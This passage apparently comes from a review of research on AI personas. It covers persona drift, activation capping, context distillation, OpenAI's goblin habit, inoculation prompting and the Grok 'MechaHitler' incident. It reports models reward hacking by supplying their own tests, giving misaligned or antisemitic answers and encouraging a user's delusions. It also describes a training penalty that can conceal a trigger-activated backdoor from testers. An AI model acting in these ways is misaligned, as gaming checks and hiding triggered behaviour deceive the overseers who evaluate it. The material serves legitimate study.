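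Length can't be the whole explanation, since some models drifted within a few steps. The two models tested in both studies also gave mixed results. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of −0.03, which agrees with Lu and colleagues. Qwen 3 32B had a gap of 0.47, and the gap was positive in all 57 sessions. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen back towards the Assistant end of the axis, its activations recovered but its score fell by 0.24. This was one test at one layer, but it suggests that the score and the axis measure different properties.

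### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instructions. In the ADHD study, reinserting the whole persona slowed the decline by 35 to 38 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 per cent. Waiting to repeat the instructions until the judges detected drift worked no better than repeating them on a fixed schedule. In the best method, a separate model compared the student's current symptoms with the earlier ratings and wrote an instruction about whichever had changed, which slowed the decline by 87 per cent. This method was partly tailored to the test, because the instructions addressed the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. It also requires extra models to monitor the conversation.

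The reminder in ContextEcho has a similar problem. In about 78 tokens, it tells the model that it is an AI without aesthetic preferences and shows it how to answer a request with a bare computer command. The model then faces questions about its preferences. Ding and colleagues compared this reminder with other insertions in Claude Sonnet 5:

| Text inserted | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
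| Example of writing a heading | 1.90 |
| Example of converting units | 2.00 |
| Example of a numbered list | 2.16 |
| Reminder with example | 2.91 |
| Reminder's instructions given twice, without example | 2.99 |

Even irrelevant examples recovered part of the lost score, so any short, orderly exchange provides some of the benefit. The reminder's content added about another 0.9 points, and its effect lasted at least 100 further messages, whereas the effect of repeating the session's original goal faded.

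Other remedies change the model's calculations. Li and colleagues proposed split-softmax, which increases the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4 per cent becomes 20 per cent. They compared it with repeating the prompt and with a method that exaggerates the prompt's effect on each next token. All three made the model follow its instructions more consistently but lowered its score on MMLU, and stronger settings lowered it further. For a given drop in MMLU score, split-softmax did at least as well as the others. Repetition worked better late in the conversation, but it used up space in the prompt.

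Lu and colleagues instead set a limit on how far the activations can move from the Assistant, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula moves a model at 3 up to 5 and leaves a model at 7 unchanged. The researchers applied the limit at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

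Capping reduced harmful answers to prompts with malicious personas by nearly 60 per cent, without an overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the researchers had chosen the best settings using the same tests, so these figures may somewhat overstate the benefit. When they replayed the conversation about a new kind of mind with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions. The replays kept the user's original messages, however, so they don't show how a user would have reacted to the new answers.

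The method requires access to a model's activations, which customers of closed models don't have. It also keeps a model near the Assistant, so it would do little for a developer who wants the model to stay in character as a vampire. None of the four tests measured role-play or fiction.

Changing activations can also have less obvious side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs tested, often by making answers more elaborate or more terse. Capping changes activations only when they go past the limit, so it may cause fewer of these side effects, but tests that mainly score correct answers could easily miss them.

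## What happens when a model is trained under a persona prompt?

Training can make a prompt's effect permanent, so developers no longer need to include the prompt. Developers also train a model under a persona prompt when they want a behaviour to appear only with that prompt, such as a playful manner that users can switch on. In both cases, they need to know whether a behaviour learned under a prompt stays tied to it.

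### Training the prompt into the weights

Context distillation, which Askell and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses two copies of a model. The first copy, p₀, keeps its original weights and reads every text with the prompt C in front. The second, p_θ, reads the same text without the prompt, and training adjusts its weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) ).

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the prompted copy gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 as the next word and "No" 0.2, while the other copy gives each 0.5. The divergence is then 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19. It is zero only when both copies give the same probabilities.

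The texts X come from a large corpus, so the second copy learns how the prompt changes predictions without memorising the prompt. In the counting example, a model that had perfectly distilled the list would predict that a text starts with 64. Fine-tuning on the list doesn't teach a model to do this.

Askell and colleagues ran only their 52-billion-parameter model with the prompt, using texts that were half ordinary pre-training data and half questions and answers from Stack Exchange. They stored the model's 50 most probable next tokens at each position, then trained models of every size to match these predictions. The smaller models were therefore also learning from a much larger one, which could explain part of their improvement.

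The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many tests, and their toxicity fell by a similar amount. They also did better than models fine-tuned on the text of the prompt, though the advantage shrank when the researchers also gave the models a short prompt. Human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53 per cent of the time, which the researchers call weak evidence of a slight decline.

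Distillation could make it possible to use prompts too long for a model to read at once. The researchers suggested repeating the process to give a model something like "a long-term memory or pseudo-identity". But once a prompt is in the weights, nobody can simply read or edit it.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit the company rewarded under one prompt and then found elsewhere. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. In the published part of that personality's system prompt, OpenAI tells the model to be a playful mentor who enjoys the world's strangeness, but doesn't mention creatures.

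The Nerdy persona accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in other responses.

The cause was a reward that OpenAI used in reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

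If the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1 to 10 per cent with the prompt and from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent without it, both rates rose tenfold, but the gap between them grew from 0.99 to 9.9 percentage points. This is roughly what would happen if training added the same amount to the log odds of a goblin in every context, as steering does in the formula from Bigelow and colleagues. If so, the reward changed the whole model, and the prompt only determined the starting rate. OpenAI hasn't published a test of this explanation.

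The habit could also spread from one model to the next, because OpenAI reused answers that models had written during reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI used a prompt to curb these mentions in Codex, its coding tool. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the instruction, which bans talk of these and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

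### Asking for the behaviour nobody wants

Inoculation prompting deliberately ties an unwanted behaviour to a prompt that the developer will later remove. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, putting "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When they removed that sentence after training, the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the sentence was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

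The same technique also reduces emergent misalignment. The researchers put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before three sets of training examples that normally cause it: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The trained models rarely gave misaligned answers without the prompt, but they kept the narrow habit they had learned, such as writing insecure code.

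Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The persona selection model leads to a similar explanation, in which the prompt changes what the behaviour implies about the assistant's character. To use invented figures, suppose that a malicious assistant writes insecure code 50 per cent of the time and an ordinary one does so 1 per cent of the time. A single example of insecure code then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the assistant is prompted to be malicious, those rates might be 90 per cent for a malicious assistant and 60 per cent for an ordinary but obedient one. The same example then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because obedience could also explain the insecure code.

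Tan and colleagues' controls fit this account. A prompt worded much like a successful one, but without mentioning errors in the code, gave no protection. The researchers also taught a small model that Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although the prompt doesn't mention language. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well.

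Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method independently, tested it on four kinds of flawed data, including programs that pass only the provided test. Prompts that drew out the bad behaviour most strongly before training tended to give the best protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case used a base model that didn't follow the prompts at all.

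Inoculation can depend on small changes in wording. To stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues told it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when a prompt asked them to.

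According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites evidence that, in reinforcement learning, the method only partly protects against reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the test.

### What a prompt can bring back

Inoculated models can still show the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against the effects of training on insecure code, but it gave misaligned answers again when prompted with "You write secure code". They could not explain why the prompt had this effect.

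In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that prompts built like the inoculation prompt can have this effect even when they mean the opposite. They found the same problem without inoculation. A version of GPT-4o trained on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 22.3 per cent of the time when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Even training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code did not reliably remove the effect.

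After inoculation, models showed less misalignment if they had trained on their own outputs or on examples that included written reasoning, but neither change reduced the rate to zero. Both practices are common in training commercial models, so those models may be less affected than the ones in these experiments.

A prompt's wording does not reliably predict whether it will bring the behaviour back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated a Qwen model with 7 billion weights against the effects of five sets of harmful advice. On average, the model gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 per cent with the inoculation prompt. Across many other prompts, the rate correlated at 0.89 with how closely the model's activations resembled those from training, and at 0.67 with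 how similar the prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. For a model trained to write in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text. These are correlations, so similar activations may not cause the behaviour to return.

Adding clean examples to the training data may help. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared this method with ordinary inoculation under prompts that didn't ask for the bad trait. The trait scored lower with clean examples in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33. Inoculating earlier in training doesn't avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied bad behaviour to an invented token for "quarantine", but system prompts that used ordinary words such as "quarantine" or "simulation" still raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to as much as 0.51.

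### When the data contains nothing bad

Inoculation also failed to prevent a change in the model's character with no obvious source in the training data. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training methods, mainly by training a Llama model with 8 billion weights on correct answers to school maths problems. They measured how often the model's answers matched Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic traits. They call an increase "persona drift", although here training causes it rather than a long conversation.

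The increase became clear only in the longest runs, of 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. Inoculation changed the model about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, though elsewhere the paper describes inoculation as reducing the drift without eliminating it. Two other methods produced almost no drift. One penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions, and the other does this and also trains it to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones.

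These results conflict less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues' method worked when the prompt described a fault that the examples had. Vennemeyer and colleagues' prompts asked for faults such as bad logic, but the maths answers were correct. The prompts also didn't mention narcissism. Inoculation requires someone to name the unwanted trait in advance, and nobody could have guessed this one from the data.

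### Distance from the default persona

Goblins also appeared under prompts that weren't used in training, while Spanish was mostly limited to the prompt it was trained under. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to explain such differences in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They propose that the default persona influences a model's behaviour under every prompt, and that each prompt adds a local persona. In their model, if the training prompt produces a persona close to the default, training changes the default persona and the behaviour spreads to other prompts. If the persona is far from the default, most of the change is limited to the training prompt.

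The researchers taught two small models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong answers and reward hacking. They trained a separate model for each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, 120 models in all, and tested each one under the other prompts as well. They measured

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

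A model that mentions goblins in 70 per cent of answers under its own prompt and 10 per cent elsewhere has a narrowness of 60 percentage points.

Before this training, the researchers had averaged each model's activations over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and calculated how far each average was from the average without a system prompt. Greater distance correlated with narrower spread. (The paper's abstract says "similarity", which reverses the result.) The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance accounts for very roughly half of the variation in spread for Qwen and a third for Llama.

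The researchers also replaced some of the trained models' activations with activations from before training. For behaviours that had stayed local, the replacement had the largest effect at the tokens of the system prompt, while for behaviours that had spread, it had the largest effect at the markers that open the assistant's reply, which are the same in every chat.

To test whether distance itself matters, Zhao and colleagues first used unrelated web texts to train a model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would under some other prompt. They then taught it the behaviours under the mentor prompt. The table gives the distance after the first stage and the narrowness, in points, after the second.

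| First stage | Distance from default | Goblins | Wrong agreement | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor answers like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor answers like an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor answers like a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Two unrelated personas | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Moving the mentor close to the default made all three behaviours spread further. But distance isn't the only influence, because the competitor version stayed further from the default than the angel version, yet its goblins spread more. Training on two unrelated personas hardly moved the mentor but reduced narrowness for wrong agreement by 9 points, so the extra training must have had some effect of its own.

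The mentor prompt is the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. In the goblin column, models trained under it with no first stage rarely mentioned goblins under other prompts, whereas at OpenAI the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests a reason. Averaged over three training prompts, models mentioned goblins in 63.8 per cent of answers under the prompt used in training and 0.4 per cent under others. When the models had first learned the habit with no system prompt, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 per cent. OpenAI's reuse of goblin-filled answers in general training data may have had a similar effect. The comparison is loose, because these small models learned from examples and OpenAI's learned the habit through rewards.

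### Keeping a behaviour behind its prompt

Zhao and colleagues used their account to design a way of containing what a model learns. They add a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = task loss under the training prompt + D_KL( f₀(·|default) ‖ f_θ(·|default) ).

Here f₀ is the original model and f_θ is the model being trained, both without a system prompt. The penalty keeps a prompt's effect out of the default behaviour, while context distillation uses the same measure to move that effect in. Llama models that learned about goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned them in 50.5 per cent of answers under other prompts. The penalty cut this to 6.1 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 60.1 to 64.0 per cent.

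A variant of the penalty also worked in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on programming problems where it could cheat by supplying its own test. After ordinary training, it cheated in 42 to 55 per cent of answers, depending on the prompt, and a prompt that forbade cheating made no difference. The rates were 23 to 45 per cent with inoculation and at most 0.2 per cent with the penalty. Under its training prompt, the model trained with the penalty solved 44.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 45.4 per cent after ordinary training and 38.0 per cent before training.

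The penalty could also help someone hide bad behaviour. In another test, the researchers trained Llama to give risky financial advice whenever the system prompt contained a certain code. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 49.3 per cent of the time even when the code was absent, which a tester would soon notice. Training with the penalty reduced that rate to 4.6 per cent, but the rate when the code was present was still 61.3 per cent.

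The account has been tested only on small models and fixed system prompts, so it may not apply to a persona that builds up over a conversation. Zhao and colleagues also say that distance can help rank prompts by how well they contain a behaviour, but can't be used to estimate how far the behaviour will spread.

Mukherjee and colleagues do estimate the amount of spread, but between subjects rather than prompts. Their line relating the two rates barely changed when they varied the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay, a standard way of keeping weights small. Changing these settings mostly moved a model along the same line, so using them to limit unsafe answers in other subjects also weakened what the model learned in the training subject.

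The choice of layers did alter the line for unsafe advice. Its slope from medical to do-it-yourself questions was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Suppose both models start with unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions and 16 per cent of do-it-yourself ones. If further training raises the medical rate to 84 per cent, the do-it-yourself rate reaches about 36 per cent in the first model and 26 per cent in the second. The shared line also has exceptions. The slope from extreme sports to medical advice was 0.16 for OLMo and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models, so a line fitted to those four would have predicted OLMo's results poorly.

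## Why can the effect not be read off the text of the prompt?

For a brief period in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, an employee had added a warning about the subject to the system prompt. Anyone who read the warning could have guessed its effect and recognised it afterwards as the cause.

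In most cases, a person can understand every sentence of a prompt and still be unable to predict how often the model will behave in a certain way. When the model does something unexpected, they may also be unable to tell which sentence caused it. Predicting behavior and finding its cause usually take experiments, which can also mislead.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without encouragement from users. xAI paused its replies that evening. The company later explained, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), that an update on the night of 7 July had put outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours.

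xAI looked for the responsible lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system and compares the results with and without it. The company blamed three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok set aside its values for the sake of an engaging reply and reinforce opinions already present in a thread, including hate speech.

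None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler, and two of them could come from a guide for social media managers. Their effect depended on the posts Grok was answering, which xAI hadn't written. A chatbot that matches the tone of a thread is friendly when the thread is friendly, but in a hateful thread the earlier posts work like in-context examples of how to be hateful.

Before xAI explained the cause, the independent researcher Simon Willison read the system prompts it had published and suspected two lines. One told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and the other told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI's explanation cited a line about offending people, but Willison found that this line was not in any version xAI had published, so even his careful reading could not have identified it. xAI's revised prompt still encouraged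 politically incorrect claims but now required empirical evidence, so xAI seems not to have considered the second line he suspected the main cause.

Others doubted that a few lines could do so much. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt. He was talking about the line on politically incorrect claims, before xAI's account appeared. Willison also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that nobody could push other companies' models into Nazism with a small change to the system prompt. If the change did unlock the behaviour, he added, that would reflect badly on xAI's efforts to make the model safe.

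xAI's own side was not consistent. The company blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. But on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's extremes through the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post.

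These accounts can all be partly true. If the behaviour stops when a line is removed, that line mattered for this model, given the rest of this prompt and these posts. The same line might not have the same effect on a model with different training. Outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was, because xAI's explanation included no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line.

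A few days later, the newly released Grok 4 also called itself MechaHitler when users asked for its surname, because it searched the internet and found jokes about the incident. xAI responded by instructing Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity. The search results that led Grok 4 to use the name entered the prompt only after the user had asked the question, so nobody could have read the whole prompt beforehand.

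### What removing a line can show

Ablation works well when a single line causes the problem, but it is misleading when the problem comes from a combination of lines. In an invented example, a company's system prompt tells a chatbot to match the user's tone and, in another line, to be as engaging as possible. Testers find that 1 per cent of replies are bad with neither line, 2 per cent with either line alone, and 30 per cent with both.

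If the testers remove the line about tone from the full prompt, the rate falls from 30 to 2 per cent, so the line appears to be responsible for 28 points. Removing only the line about engagement gives the same result. These two shares add up to 56 points, but the two lines together added only 29. If the testers instead start with neither line and add one, the rate rises by only one point, so each line seems almost harmless.

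| How the testers measure a line's share | Tone | Engagement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the full prompt | 28 | 28 | 56 |
| Add it to a prompt with neither line | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average over both orders of adding the lines | 14.5 | 14.5 | 29 |

The last row gives the Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors. They always add up to the whole effect. Deleting one line would nearly eliminate the problem, but a developer who saw 14.5 points for each line might expect that to only halve it.

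It is more informative to report the combination separately:

30 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 27.

Each line adds 1 point by itself, and the remaining 27 points appear only when both lines are present. No division of those 27 points between the lines is more correct than any other.

Some of this could be an effect of using percentages. In the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, influences add up in log odds. In the invented case, each line alone roughly doubles the odds of a bad reply. If the two effects added in log odds, both lines together would roughly quadruple the odds and produce about 4 per cent bad replies. The rate in the example is 30 per cent, so the lines reinforce each other even when their effects are measured in log odds.

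Testers can also make the opposite mistake. If either line alone were enough to produce 30 per cent bad replies, removing just one would change nothing, and testers would wrongly conclude that neither line matters. To avoid this, they have to test combinations of lines, and a prompt with 20 lines has more than a million. Rare behaviour also takes many replies to measure. To have a four-in-five chance of telling a rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, testers need about 2,300 replies to each version of the prompt.

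The same reasoning applies to the argument over whether the prompt or the model was responsible for Grok's bad posts. If the posts required both the outdated lines and a model whose training had left it susceptible to them, neither was solely responsible, just as the 27 points can't be credited to a single line. xAI could stop the behaviour by removing the lines, and better training might also have stopped it.

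*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of a software agent, though it measured ability and not character. The components were planning instructions, tools, a memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt to reflect after each step. On questions that require facts from several documents, a small Llama model scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five.

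A simple sum of the components' separate effects accounted for about 92 per cent of the variation among the 32 scores. It also predicted left-out combinations better than a formula with a term for every pair of components. This gives some support to judging the parts of a prompt one at a time, but there were exceptions, including components that did harm in one combination and helped in another. Effects also differed between models. Adding reflection to tools lowered the score by 0.072 in the Llama model with 8 billion weights and raised it by the same amount in the one with 70 billion. The exact match is a coincidence, and the reversal needs repeating because Liu ran the larger model only once per combination.

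### Prompts that work for reasons other than their meaning

A prompt's effect may have little to do with its meaning. In 2021, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick gave models a few training examples along with written instructions for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models often learned about as fast with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with good ones. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones hardly hurt performance. The same year, Mingkai Deng and colleagues used a program to search for effective prompts. The prompts it found were often ungrammatical gibberish, and they also worked on other models.

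Formatting could matter even more. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that varying details in a prompt such as spacing, separators and capital letters changed the accuracy of one Llama 2 model by up to 76 percentage points.

Those models are out of date, and some of the sensitivity may have come from the scoring. Many earlier studies compared the probabilities of the answer options or searched the reply for an exact string, so a right answer in unexpected words counted as wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with twelve versions of each prompt. With scoring based on probabilities, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across prompt versions. When another language model judged the answers, Gemma's accuracy averaged about 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

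Changing the scoring method also made the ranking of models more stable. For four open models on the same questions, the average correlation between rankings from different versions of the prompt rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On maths problems, a scoring program that recognised equivalent answers already gave stable results, which supports the view that rigid scoring was the problem.

The argument is convincing for average accuracy, but averages can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of questions from all six tests. For 73 per cent of the questions, all twelve versions led to the same verdict. For the rest, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. They can still affect a user who asks a question only once. In *Model Hypnosis*, rewording an irrelevant story reversed a moral judgement,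 which is also a change in a single answer.

A model can perform much worse with the worst wording of a prompt than with the average one. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a benchmark in which even strong open models did substantially worse with the least favourable of several equivalent prompts, and it was often unpredictable which prompt that would be.

Better scoring also helps less with personas, because there is no correct answer for a judge to recognise. A test question is part of the prompt, and a leading one can supply the persona it is supposed to detect. In the Personascope test, Berczi and colleagues found that several of their early results fell sharply when they replaced leading questions with open ones. On one item, which asked a fine-tuned Voldemort model to step out of character, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.00. Two other scores fell from 0.94 to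 0.55 and from 0.95 to 0.45. The researchers now use the open questions for their main results.

A model's answer may also stay the same while the way the model reaches it changes. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, applied the calculation that gave the earlier figure of 27 points to the words of multiple-choice questions. They hid every possible combination of words, recorded the log odds of the correct answer each time, and worked out what each combination contributed beyond its parts. In "He is a green hand", for instance, "green" and "hand" together suggest a beginner, which neither word does alone.

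The researchers then made trivial changes to the surrounding text, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, most of the important combinations more than doubled their contribution, lost more than half of it or reversed direction. Across 50 open models, sensitivity was lower in larger models, in fine-tuned models and when the prompt included sample answers. Users wouldn't write text with missing words, so some of this instability may be a reaction to the gaps. The instability is still a reason to doubt that two prompts are interchangeable just because they gave the same answer once.

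### Asking the model

Even the model itself can fail to predict how a change to a prompt will affect its answer. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether an edit would change their own answers, then ran both versions to check. In one arithmetic problem, they inserted a short misleading statement. The correct answer was 623, but with the insertion GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. Both models had been shown the original and edited prompts, and both predicted that their answer would stay the same.

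In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a program that finds the largest number in a list. In three of five runs, it used a built-in function instead of a loop. The researchers then told it to introduce variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", which resemble the Python words for writing loops. Opus 4.7 predicted that it would still avoid loops, since the instruction didn't require any, but it wrote one in all five runs. Its reasoning about the instruction's meaning was sound, but the names themselves had an effect.

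Accuracy can overstate a model's skill in this kind of test. If only 5 per cent of edits change a model's answers, it can be right 95 per cent of the time by always predicting no change. The researchers therefore measured how much better each model did than a rule of that sort. The models showed limited skill, and some smaller models were better at this task than several of the strongest. Reinforcement learning improved the skill in three open models, but further tests gave no clear sign that they had gained special access to the causes of their answers.

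A chatbot's explanation after the fact is no more reliable than a reading of its prompt. PolitiFact reports that on the day of the Grok incident, Grok attributed its posts to "an earlier model iteration". xAI later investigated and blamed the instructions.

### From one prompt or model to the next

A developer who can't predict an effect from the text can still measure it. The measurement is much more useful if it also holds for the next version of the prompt and the next model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, using 57 attributes such as age, religion and tolerance for risk. Each prompt described a person with one attribute and asked the model to choose between options A and B.

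They measured a persona effect as the change in the log odds of choosing A when one attribute changes:

effect = log odds of A with one value − log odds of A with the other value.

Suppose that a model chooses a risky investment 80 per cent of the time when prompted to act as someone who accepts high risk, and 50 per cent of the time when prompted to act as someone who avoids it. The log odds are 1.39 and 0, so the effect, measured as the difference between them, is 1.39. If further training doubles the effect to 2.77 and leaves the risk-averse persona at 50 per cent, the risk-accepting persona will choose the investment 94 per cent of the time.

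In seven open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, these effects were on average between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large after post-training as in the base models. Post-training did not change all the effects by the same factor. In OLMo 3, its first stage strengthened the effects for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effects of gender for all three question types.

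Part of this unevenness was predictable. The researchers predicted OLMo 3's answers to new questions better with a separate multiplier for each combination than with one shared multiplier. The improvement was reliable but small, with the typical error falling by about 4 per cent. Qwen 2.5 was the only other model to show a clear improvement under the strictest statistical test.

The multipliers hardly helped with other models. Zhou and colleagues tried each model's pattern on each of the others, for 42 pairings, adjusting only its overall strength. In 40 of them, the borrowed pattern gave worse predictions than a single shared multiplier. When they allowed one more adjustment, the borrowed patterns were no longer clearly worse, but they were not clearly better either. They conclude that persona effects can be "predictable without being portable", because any success came from fitting the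 new model's own data.

Rewording the prompt caused a similar problem within a single model. The original prompts gave a persona and a situation and asked "Which option would you choose?" The reworded ones described a respondent in the third person and asked for that person's selection. The researchers tried to predict each effect under the new wording from the effect on the same question under the old one. Their score is

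Q² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared effects).

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than assuming the persona makes no difference. At 0.75, the typical error is half as large as the typical effect.

| Model | Old effects unchanged | One shared multiplier | Separate multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| OLMo 3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.750 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.814 |
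| Qwen 3 | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.826 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.839 |

In most of the models, the old measurements were still a fair guide after the wording changed. In Qwen 3 they were nearly useless until the researchers rescaled them, so the new wording had mainly changed how strongly the model responded to personas in general. Rescaling the old measurements with separate multipliers worked better than leaving them unchanged in all six models, but fitting the multipliers required data from the new prompt. Changing only the sample answers usually made the old measurements less inaccurate than changing the wording did.

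Comparing the patterns directly would have overstated their similarity. The multipliers fitted to the old and new prompts correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, but most of that agreement came from their shared average. After the researchers subtracted this average, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

A trait's effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. When the researchers placed a single trait inside a full profile of a person, its effect in base models shrank to between 2 and 10 per cent of its size in a short prompt. A sentence such as "You accept moderate risk" means the same in both prompts, so a reader cannot predict this difference from the sentence's meaning.

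Knowledge of real people is also a poor guide to what a persona will do. For example, a model's answers as a pensioner and as a student will often not differ in the way real pensioners' and students' answers do. On questions from American surveys, the models got the direction of differences between groups right only 57 to 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95 per cent of the time.

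All the models in the study are small, and they could answer only A or B. Effects might carry over more or less easily in free conversation. Updating the measurements is also laborious, because the study's recommended method uses 64 questions per attribute and takes about 36,700 prompts for each pair of models.

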